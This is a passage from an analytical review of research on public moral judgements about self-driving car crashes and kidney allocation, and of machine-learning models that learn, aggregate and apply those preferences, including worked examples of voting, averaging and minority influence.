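Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked about a collision that might not happen, whereas in the surveys above somebody always dies. A pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The researchers set the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 20, 50 or 80 percent. They told some participants that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 percent, and others that the car could not estimate it.

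*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85 percent of the 872 participants wanted the car to stay in its lane. The share was about 70 percent when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian faced a 20 percent risk and the bystander a 50 percent risk. When both faced a 50 percent risk, participants still considered it more acceptable to stay.

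A car that minimised expected harm would swerve if the pedestrian's risk was 80 percent and the bystander's was 50. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard braking in lane as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise expected harm. This default is also more practical, because the car does not need to work out what would happen if it swerved.

A second experiment, with 766 people, tested whether knowing the outcome changes the judgement. When the car had stayed in its lane, participants' opinions of what it should do were the same whether or not it had hit someone. When it had swerved, about 40 percent preferred swerving if it had hit no one, but less than 20 percent did if it had hit someone. A manufacturer whose cars swerve can therefore expect to lose public support after the first bad outcome, even if the decision was sound given what the car could have known.

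Visitors to the Moral Machine had only a weak preference for staying on course, so uncertainty may strengthen that preference. But in this experiment the swerving car endangers someone standing on the pavement, and people may object to cars driving onto pavements at any level of risk, so the scenario cannot separate the two explanations.

Some philosophers suspected that moral judgements about risks differ in kind from judgements about certain deaths, which would make most crash dilemmas useless as training data. *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) tested this by changing the odds in the trolley problem step by step. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) gives the results from 1,011 Americans, who each judged one case. In the standard version, 92 percent would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1 percent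 chance of escaping, 91 percent still would. The share fell gradually as the chance of escape rose to 20 and then 50 percent, and was 49 percent when the chance was 80 percent.

Expected deaths could explain that final figure. If five people have an 80 percent chance of escaping together, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as on the other track. People who cared only about expected deaths would have no reason to prefer either track, so an even split would be unsurprising. But support had already fallen at a 50 percent chance of escape, where the expected deaths are 2.5 against 1 and anyone minimizing them would still divert the trolley. Not everyone can have been making this calculation, which suggests that some participants gave extra weight to leaving people a chance.

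Krügel and Uhl then replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car passing roadworks, with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident was never more than 1 percent. When the risk was equal on both sides, 90 percent of participants chose to endanger the lone worker. This share fell as the risk to the five workers fell, in almost the same way as in the trolley cases. This is good evidence that the preference for protecting more people carries over from certain deaths to small risks. The result also fits the findings of Meder and colleagues if people rely on the normal rules of the road when one life is at risk on each side, but depart from them to protect a larger group.

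Krügel also reports a survey of 1,807 people, representative of the German population, who positioned a self-driving car between two other vehicles. Moving closer to one vehicle raised the chance of hitting it, and the total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher chance of a collision in return for a less severe one. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger.

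Participants made the same trade-off when told to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car, and a follow-up test confirmed that they knew the middle was safest for them. This agrees with the later survey in eight countries, although generous answers carried no real risk for participants in either survey. A model trained on dilemmas in which deaths are certain could therefore overestimate how selfish passengers want their cars to be.

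In another experiment, with 1,138 Americans, Krügel and two colleagues varied what the car would do after a crash. In two versions of the dilemma, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident if it took one path, but not if it took the other. In a third version, neither path was linked to any such behaviour. Any collision would be fatal whatever the car did afterwards, but the difference in its behaviour still substantially changed which path participants chose. The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not include post-crash behaviour.

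### Deciding from the driver's seat

People who answer a survey can take their time, and they see at most a drawing of the crash. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, including Peter König of Osnabrück University, tried to get closer to the real situation in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). They put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles, picked at random from objects, animals and people, appeared ahead, one in each lane. Participants had to choose which to hit.

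The researchers could describe the choices well by giving each obstacle a fixed utility, which they call its "value of life". This works only if the choices are reasonably consistent across pairs. If most drivers spared a dog over a goat, a goat over a deer and a deer over a dog, no set of values could fit all three. The good fit is therefore evidence that the drivers' preferences were consistent, at least as a group. Each participant made only nine choices in each condition, and the researchers pooled everyone's answers, so the values need not describe any individual.

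Choices became less consistent under severe time pressure. Sütfeld and colleagues see this as a reason to let software decide, since it can apply in milliseconds a rule that people have had years to debate. They also argue that such software should follow decisions people make in the same context. These positions are in some tension, because a driver in a real emergency has almost no time to decide. If time pressure makes people less consistent, their considered answers are probably better training data than their reactions at the wheel.

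Virtual reality can also change the answer itself. An experiment in *Virtual Morality* compared a written version of the footbridge case with one in virtual reality. Among people who read about it, 10 percent said it was acceptable to push the man, and the same share said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63.3 percent pushed him. The researchers suggest that seeing the consequences of doing nothing outweighs the aversion to pushing. The groups were small (about 30 people each, judging by the reported statistics), and participants in a headset know that nobody will really die. But the written answers are no firmer, since 51 percent of the Moral Machine's visitors endorsed the same push, compared with 10 percent in this experiment.

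Answers to driving dilemmas seem to depend less on the medium. The two studies in *How does the method change what we measure?* compared written and virtual-reality versions of traffic dilemmas and found only minor shifts in behaviour, even though participants in the second study found it easier to put themselves in the naturalistic situation (5.1 out of 7, against 4.2 for text). The researchers note that a driver may see both options as actively causing harm. That would help explain the difference from the footbridge case, where one option is to do nothing and the other is to push a stranger to his death.

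Some preferences also change less than others when the setting changes. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues, who put people in the cab of a virtual trolley and gave them 2.5 seconds to choose a track. Participants saved a group over one person in 96 percent of cases, but saved a woman over a man in only about 58 percent. When Bigman and Gray asked a written question, 87.7 percent saved women. The participants and the scenarios differed, but these results suggest that a model can rely much more on the preference for saving more people than on the preference for saving women.

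All of these experiments make people choose whom to sacrifice, a choice drivers almost never face. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied ordinary traffic instead. They varied whether the driver's character was good or bad, whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules, and whether a collision followed. In the theory they tested, someone rushing an injured passenger to hospital counts as a good driver and a speeding drunk as a bad one. In their first study, 457 professional ethicists either read descriptions or watched video clips. Their second study used members of the public and a more immersive format.

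The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on how people judged the driving. The effects of obeying the rules and avoiding a collision were less reliable, and all three effects depended partly on whether people read about the scene or watched it. Ethicists tended to agree in their verdicts even when they favoured different moral theories, which gives some hope of finding shared standards for everyday driving.

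Applying these judgements to self-driving cars is harder. A drunk driver's speeding is worse than an ambulance driver's because of their motives, and software has no such motives. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read something like character into how a car accelerates, brakes and deals with other traffic. In that case, their approval will depend on driving style, which the Moral Machine never varied. Otherwise, the strongest influence on their judgements of human drivers will be absent when they judge self-driving cars, and a model trained on judgements of human drivers may transfer badly.

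### Asking the same person again

Most of the experiments so far compare different groups of people, so they cannot show whether any one person gives consistent answers. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, but their studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

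Each session contained 60 comparisons between two patients, who differed in eight features, including how many years of life a transplant would add, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how long they had waited. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions at random so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

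For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured instability as the share of a person's answers that differed from the one they gave most often. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose Patient A eight times would have an instability of 20 percent. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent across the six comparisons. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 38 percent, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. Participants were therefore far from random, though on the hardest comparisons their instability was about half what coin tosses would produce.

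Participants' answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less steady when the features were evenly divided. Participants also changed their answers more if they took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversals are not just random noise. But noise would produce much the same pattern, which weakens their argument. A person with fixed values who makes small random errors in weighing them will reverse close decisions more often than easy ones.

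To look for real change, the researchers fitted a separate preference model to each person's answers from each session. They then had each pair of models predict 10,000 new comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, as one would expect if people's values were drifting, but the correlation was only −0.12.

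The researchers also divided participants according to whether their answers and their models were steadier than the median. The 147 people who were steady on both measures came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Another 55 people gave unsteady answers but had steady models. Their way of deciding hardly changed, so their unsteady answers look like noise around a fixed preference. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures weighted the features differently from one session to the next. They also answered faster than the group of 55, which suggests they thought less about each case.

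This method only partly separates noise from real change. A model fitted to 60 answers from an inconsistent person will differ between sessions even if the person's values stay the same. Real change is also hard to interpret, because people who use fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what they care about, or they may be tired. Keswani and colleagues accept that people's choices, without their reasons, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

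People who give unsteady answers are harder for a machine to learn from, whatever the cause. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on most of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. A language model trained on everyone's combined answers showed a smaller gap, of 5 points, but only because it did worse for every group. They also tested how well a model fitted to one session predicted later ones. For the unsteadiest group, errors increased over time in three of the four tests.

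Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time for no predictable reason, even a perfect model of their values will get those answers wrong. This matters less for a machine that combines many people's judgements, since random errors tend to cancel out in a large group. It would matter more for Millar's proposal that passengers choose how their own car behaves, because a passenger might answer a hard case differently a week later.

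Drift would not cancel out if many people changed their minds in the same direction. Two weeks is too short to show how far answers might drift, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Engineers could retrain a model and give recent answers more weight. This would suit people who have thought further about the question, but it would replace careful judgements with careless ones if people had only grown tired of it. The researchers therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

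## Models trained to predict and apply moral judgements

Surveys record what people say about particular cases, but a machine on the road or in a hospital will face cases that nobody was asked about. In 2017, Conitzer and four co-authors proposed using machine learning to judge these new cases, by training a program on people's answers and the morally relevant features of each dilemma. Such a program could also estimate how wrong an action is, or how likely it is to be wrong.

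In a narrow field such as car crashes, many of the features are easy to name, including the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a program meant to work in many fields, the researchers suggested borrowing broader features from moral psychology, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Some judgements also depend on what happened earlier. In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which the experimenter triples and gives to a second player. The second player may then return some of it. Many people think it wrong for the second player to keep everything, because the first player took a risk by trusting them, and a list of how much each player ends up with would not include that risk.

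Anyone who trains a program this way has to decide whether it should predict people's answers or give coherent judgements. The wording and order of questions affect people's answers, and only a program meant to predict them should reproduce these effects. Critics objected that such a program could never be morally better than the people it learned from. Conitzer and his co-authors replied that combining many people's views can remove mistakes peculiar to individuals. But it does not remove mistakes that most people share, so if the Moral Machine's visitors were wrong to favour people of higher status, averaging their choices would preserve the error.

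### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system of this kind for crash dilemmas, using 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. It works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. **Learning.** The researchers fit a separate preference model to each voter's answers.
3. **Summary.** They combine these models into a single model.
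4. **Aggregation.** When a car faces a dilemma, its software applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

The researchers describe each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as girls, male athletes and dogs, and another gives the total. The remaining two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally.

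In the learning step, write x for an outcome's row of numbers and β for a voter's weights. The outcome's typical utility is the weighted sum β·x. People do not always choose the outcome with the higher typical utility, so the model adds a random amount to each utility, drawn from a normal distribution with variance ½. The difference between two utilities then has variance 1, and the probability that the voter prefers x to z is

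P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the two typical utilities are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If x is ahead by 1 it is about 84 percent, and if x is ahead by 2 it is about 98 percent.

The researchers choose the weights by maximum likelihood. The formula gives a probability for each of the voter's actual answers, and they pick the weights that make the product of these probabilities as large as possible. The logarithm of this product has no local maxima below its highest value, so a computer can maximise it quickly, which matters with 1.3 million voters.

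A self-driving car with a fraction of a second to act cannot run a separate model for each of 1.3 million voters. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore average the weights of the voters' models in advance, and they prove that the averaged weights produce utilities as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities.

Here is an invented example with three voters and three features: people saved, children saved, and whether the car stays on course. Option A swerves and saves three adults, so its row is (3, 0, 0). Option B stays on course and saves one child, so its row is (1, 1, 1).

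| | Weights | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Voter 2 | (0.2, 1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 79% |
| Voter 3 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Average | (0.5, 0.7, 0.37) | 1.5 | 1.57 | 53% |

The car takes option B, whose average is only 0.07 higher. If the first voter's weight on people saved were 1.2 instead of 1, the averages would be 1.70 for A and 1.63 for B, and the car would swerve. Two of the three voters would still prefer B, but the first voter's stronger preference for A would outweigh theirs.

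### What the theorem proves

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Plurality counts only first places. Borda count awards points by rank, so with five options the first earns four points and the last earns none. Designers of a voting machine would seem to need a reason to prefer one rule to another.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters for their summary model. Their Theorem 4.1 covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because voters have moved it up their rankings. Plurality, Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. Under any such rule, the option with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first place, so the car only has to calculate that utility for each option and choose the highest.

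The proof depends on swapping two options. If A has a higher typical utility than B, then swapping them in any ranking that places A above B never makes that ranking more probable under the model. The predicted votes therefore always support A at least as well as B, so a rule that elected B without A would have to be biased towards B or penalise options for rising in the rankings.

They also proved that, under Borda count, removing a losing option from the summary model's list never changes the winner. This is not true of rankings in general. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one ballot from each half, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v, which both lost, are removed, y beats x by 3 points to 2. A car that behaved like this might choose a different victim because a path it was not going to take had become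 blocked.

The theorem applies only to the summary model, which treats all disagreement as random variation around a single set of weights. That model does not fit a public divided into two firm camps. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent voters more accurately, but acknowledge that their aggregation theory would not apply to it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

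The researchers generated 3,000 test dilemmas to find out how much the averaging step loses. For each one, they drew voters at random, used each voter's model to produce a ranking, and found the winner by Borda count. The summary model picked the same winner in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

These figures measure agreement between the summary model and a vote by the fitted models. The researchers could not check agreement with the real voters, because nobody knows how those 1.3 million people would have decided the test dilemmas. The summary model and the vote can also differ from each other. In the altered example above, where the first voter's weight is 1.2, the three models together choose B about 54 percent of the time, but the averaged weights favour A.

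The models of individual voters are a weaker part of the system. Each voter made about 14 comparisons on average, which is too few to determine 23 weights. The researchers tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights were known. With 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models found the right winner among five options only 74.6 percent of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, this rose to 88.2 percent.

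Having so few answers also makes the size of the weights unreliable. If a set of weights correctly predicts all of a voter's answers, doubling every weight makes those answers look more probable, so the answers don't determine how large the weights should be. Yet a voter with larger weights has more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel out across so many voters. Asking each voter more questions also helps. In a later project on food donations, many participants answered up to 100 questions, and the models trained on their answers predicted individual answers with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

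### Letting one person's answers inform another's model

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more from a few answers per person. They described each of the Moral Machine's characters by more general features, so a female doctor, for example, counts as both a woman and a doctor. An answer about one character then also provides information about others who share a feature.

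They then used a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, such as a country, and estimates the individual and group weights together. If someone's answers reveal little about how they value the elderly, the model uses an estimate close to the group's average, and gives the person's own answers more influence as they accumulate. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together. If people who place a high value on babies also tend to place a high value on pregnant women, a person's answer about one helps to predict their answer about the other.

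The researchers tested the hierarchical model on samples of 4 to 128 people, using each person's first eight answers for training and the other five for testing. They compared it with a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person separately. Adding people did not improve the separate models, since one person's answers had no effect on another's. The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as people were added and outperformed both. This result, unlike the 98.2 percent, is based on real answers that the model had not seen. The hierarchical model's drawback is that it will make someone with unusual views who has answered only a few questions look more conventional than they are.

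Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with how long 1,727 Americans took to answer. People were slower on dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving close to 50 percent. The researchers took this as evidence that the model represents how people actually resolve dilemmas. The evidence is weak, because any model that predicts choices reasonably well will identify close decisions, and people usually take longer over close decisions whatever process they use to decide.

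### Using a neural network to find missing features

A simple formula may predict moral judgements badly because people are inconsistent or because the formula leaves something out. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, separated these explanations by training a neural network on the same data. A neural network can learn complicated combinations of features that nobody specified in advance, although it is hard to interpret. If it predicts much better than the formula, the formula must be leaving something out.

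The data were 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each model was trained on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
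| Neural network | 77.4% |

The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the network predicted people's choices much better than the best formula. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally. Visitors saved the woman 78 percent of the time. The network predicted 80 percent, but the formula predicted only 41 percent because it applied the usual penalty for crossing illegally. People evidently care much less about a pedestrian breaking the law when the alternative is saving a pet. The formula also underestimated how strongly people favour a child when age is the main difference between the two sides.

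Agrawal and colleagues added six features to the formula, one for each type of conflict, such as humans against animals or old against young. This raised its accuracy to 77.1 percent, almost as high as the network's. The remaining errors suggested further exceptions. For example, the preference for humans over animals weakened or disappeared when all the humans were criminals.

Even the network was wrong about 23 percent of the time, but much of this error may come from disagreement between people rather than from anything important the network missed. None of these models used information about who was answering. If 78 percent of visitors save the pregnant woman, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be wrong about the other 22 percent. Only personal models like those of Kim and colleagues could predict this disagreement.

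The six added features match the types of dilemma that the Moral Machine's designers built into the website. The researchers suggest that visitors, who were not told about these types, worked them out for themselves. Real crashes will seldom involve such clear choices between old and young, or between humans and pets, so features that close the gap on this website may be less useful on a road.

### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

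Kidney exchange is a better test of applying learned preferences, because computers already make the allocations. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. If two such patients can each use the other's donor, they can swap. With many patients, the possible swaps become too complicated for a person to sort out, so exchanges use algorithms. Committees usually decide how much priority to give different patients.

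In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues drew these priorities from the public instead. They first asked 100 people to name characteristics that should and should not affect who gets a kidney. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Letting participants choose the features reduces the researchers' influence but does not remove it. The instructions gave age as an example, and 80 people named it.

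The researchers turned the three characteristics into eight imaginary patients, who were aged 30 or 70, had been light or heavy drinkers, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. From their answers, the researchers gave each patient a score p, using the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the probability that someone prefers patient i to patient j is

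p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The healthy young light drinker scored 1, and the otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first over the second about 81 percent of the time, or 1/(1 + 0.236). The old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

The scores only show how often people would choose one patient over another, so a score of 1 against 0.236 does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues thought the main weakness of this approach was that it used such scores as measures of benefit to society. Freedman's team reduced this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive kidneys, then uses the scores to choose between solutions that help that many. Participants had never said whether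 they would save two favoured patients or three others, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to let the scores decide such cases.

In simulations covering five years, the standard and the adapted algorithms both found matches for about 62 percent of patients. The standard algorithm treated all eight types alike, while the adapted one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among patients whose own or donor's blood type made them hard to match. For everyone else, there were usually enough possible swaps that the priorities made little difference.

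Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the same order, and the results hardly changed. This largely resolves the concern about the size of the scores, at least for breaking ties, because the results depended on the order in which people ranked the patients. But if a car uses learned weights to choose between groups of different sizes, the size of the weights can affect its decision. In the three-voter example, a small change in one weight reversed the decision without changing any voter's preferred option.

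The study shows that the technical steps can work together, from asking people which features matter to changing who is matched. The researchers did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, however. They wanted doctors, patients and donors to help set priorities, and thought the people making the judgements should have expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

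### Training a driving policy on human feedback

The systems described so far score outcomes and choose the best. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to choose a driving action directly. The network takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. The researchers wrote 200 such situations, each described by 40 numbers, and kept 40 of the situations for testing. They did not test the network in a driving simulator.

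They labelled the situations using a written codebook. The utilitarian label was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The label they called Kantian was always to stay on course, so the network could predict it without using any information about the situation. They used the Kantian labels only to check that the training worked.

The human preferences came from a separate exercise in which two people with no formal training in ethical theory compared driving decisions in pairs and chose the more ethical one in each pair. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these answers and used it as a reward. The network tried actions, received a score for each, and gradually shifted towards those that scored well. The learned preferences made up 70 percent of the score, and the rest came from built-in safety rules.

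After this training, the network chose the utilitarian action in 42.5 percent of the test situations. When the researchers trained it without human feedback, using only the built-in reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. They report that the network trained on feedback often sacrificed the car's occupants when this did not minimise casualties, and conclude that it had faithfully learned a human preference for self-sacrifice. In their view, human feedback teaches a network the ethics people live by rather than philosophers' definitions of ethics.

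The results do not support such a broad conclusion. Swerving left was the right answer in half of the 200 situations, yet the network trained on feedback never did it. It is hard to see why a preference for self-sacrifice would stop the network from ever swerving left. The researchers also found that, during training, the network's learned reward levelled off while its performance on the utilitarian goal kept falling. They attribute this to the reward model overfitting noise in the preferences.

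The 42.5 percent also measures agreement with the codebook, not with the two raters, so it doesn't measure how well the network learned the raters' preferences. Measuring that would require new comparisons from the same raters. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to separate personal quirks from common attitudes. The experiment does show that adding human feedback can make a machine depart from a rule its designers want it to follow. Designers who want to minimize casualties can write that rule directly, and should collect preferences only if they are willing to let the answers change it.

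### Choices and the reasons behind them

All these models learn from people's choices, and researchers judge most of them by how well they reproduce those choices. Freedman and colleagues argue that a machine should also be able to show why an act is wrong, because otherwise it cannot justify a controversial decision and nobody can tell when it has made a mistake. For example, a patient who is refused a kidney may reasonably want a better explanation than that most people would probably have made the same decision.

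Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, think that if researchers build a model from features that people consider morally relevant, the features that predict a person's judgement may, at least sometimes, be the person's reasons for it. A deep neural network trained on people's own descriptions of dilemmas might instead predict their judgements from patterns of words that nobody would accept as reasons. A model built from morally relevant features could help a transplant surgeon who is woken at three in the morning to make a decision. Trained on decisions the surgeon made when rested, it would show when the new choice was out of line with them, and the surgeon could reconsider.

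A model can use the right features but combine them in the wrong way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that people make moral judgements by adding up considerations with fixed weights. Having several children to support may count in a patient's favour, but much less if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

Interviews partly support this doubt. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to choose between kidney patients and explain their choices. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated features in ways a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when they believed the risk of dying on dialysis rose. One participant looked first at the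 years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that measure.

People with different rules often make the same choice, particularly when every important feature favours one patient, but they may choose differently in new cases. Suppose someone values having any dependents as much as five extra years of life, and does not care how many dependents there are. A model trained only on patients with one dependent or none could fit this person's choices perfectly with a weight of 1 per dependent and 0.2 per year. If one patient has one dependent and 15 years to gain, and another has four dependents and 10 years to gain, the model scores them 4 and 6 and picks the second. The person would pick the first, because both patients have dependents and the first has more years to gain.

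Researchers could fix this model by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, but different people would need different fixes. Programs that learn if-then rules can represent thresholds more naturally. Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every moral situation with such rules might take an unmanageable number of them, and that each person would need a tailored set.

The interviews do not rule out weighted sums. A few participants gave each patient points and compared the totals. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up came closest to their own, although they could not give exact weights. People may also construct reasons after making a choice, so their interview answers are not a direct record of how they decided. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the conversation,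 so a model of their earlier answers would have captured views that they abandoned once they had to explain them.

For *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 Americans on whether an AI's reasoning should resemble a person's. Respondents considered three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one explained them truthfully and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Of the respondents, 86.6 percent said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third. Clear majorities preferred it for advice on moral dilemmas and for decisions about medical allocation, bail and military targets. Far fewer cared how an AI predicted the weather.

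The researchers asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Most participants considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable. When participants ranked possible systems, their first choice was one with human-like reasoning that they could easily understand and modify. They preferred human-like reasoning they could not modify to unfamiliar reasoning they could modify.

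The descriptions probably influenced these answers. Few people would turn down the reasoning of a "thoughtful, informed person" for reasoning that may feel "foreign", especially when the choice involves no trade-off. Participants did not have to say how many extra deaths they would accept for a car that reasons as they do. Some critics hold that performance is the only sound basis for trusting a machine.

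Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy matters most in many settings, but see no reason in principle why human-like reasoning should be less accurate. The Moral Machine data give this view some support. Agrawal and colleagues closed most of the gap in accuracy between a simple formula and a neural network by adding features that people would recognise. But their formula still added up weights, and they did not test whether visitors to the Moral Machine website had decided that way.

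## Arguments about averaging judgements and giving them authority

Even a model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly would not settle how to combine the answers of people who disagree, or why a car should obey the result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, addresses the first question, and much of it applies to self-driving cars. The second is a question for moral and political philosophy.

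### When the average overrules the majority

In the earlier example with three voters, the average shifted to option A (saving three adults) when the first voter's weight on people saved rose from 1 to 1.2, although two of the three voters still preferred option B (saving one child). The table shows how strongly each voter prefers A or B after the change.

| | Utility of B minus utility of A | Probability of choosing B |
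|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1.9 | 3% |
| Voter 2 | +0.8 | 79% |
| Voter 3 | +0.9 | 82% |
| Average | −0.07 | 54% |

An average puts no limit on how much one voter can contribute, so the first voter's lead of 1.9 for A outweighs the other two voters' combined lead of 1.7 for B. In a vote, each voter contributes at most one vote. If the first voter's weight on people saved rose to 12, the lead for A would grow to 23.5, but B's expected share of the vote would fall only from 54 to 53 percent.

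Noothigattu and colleagues wanted their summary model to give every voter equal importance, as a vote does. They found no straightforward way to calculate such a model, so they averaged utilities instead. In their tests, averaging nearly always picked the same winner as the modelled vote, so reversals like this one are probably uncommon among the Moral Machine's visitors.

The reversal might be defensible if the weights measured how much people care, since it may be right to follow one person who minds enormously over two who hardly mind. But the model assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's answers, so a large weight means only that a voter's answers are easy to predict. Averaging therefore gives more influence to someone who applies a simple rule without exception than to someone who sees force in both sides and wavers, even if the second person cares more.

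An obvious fix is to rescale each voter's weights so that their squares add up to 1. In the example, this shrinks the first voter's lead for A to 1.46. The other two voters' leads for B become 0.77 and 0.80, which total 1.57, so B wins again.

### How averaging treats a minority

Rescaled weights have their own problem, which Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found by studying a population split into a majority and a minority. They assume that everyone in a group has the same weights, and that the options differ evenly in every direction, so no feature is at stake more often than another. The angle between the two groups' weights then determines how often the groups disagree. They disagree on half of all comparisons at 90 degrees and on five-sixths at 150 degrees.

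Suppose that 70 percent of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30 percent care only about whether it stays on course. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie at 90 degrees to each other. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which lies 23 degrees from the majority's weights. The minority's share of disputes won is 23 divided by 90, or about 26 percent, so it wins somewhat less often than its numbers would suggest. The formula that Feffer and colleagues derived gives these results for other cases:

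| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

A minority that nearly agrees with everyone else gets almost its full share of influence, but one that strongly disagrees gets much less. This is because nearly opposite sets of weights mostly cancel out when averaged, leaving a result that points in the majority's direction.

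Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. If the two groups voted on each dilemma, the majority would win every dispute. Honest averaging protects the minority better because it lets them win the disputes the majority cares least about, which is a reasonable compromise. Feffer and colleagues instead compare averaging with a proportional share, and it falls short of that standard. Real groups are less united than these, and real crashes do not vary evenly in every direction, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show that someone who averages weights for convenience is also deciding how much say a minority gets, probably without meaning to.

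### Answering strategically

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. The 70 percent majority could do better by pretending to dislike cars that stay on course and reporting weights of (0.90, −0.43). It would then contribute (0.63, −0.30) to the average, and the minority would contribute (0, 0.30). These add up to (0.63, 0), which ranks every pair of options exactly as the majority does. The minority would lose every dispute and could not do better by changing its own answer.

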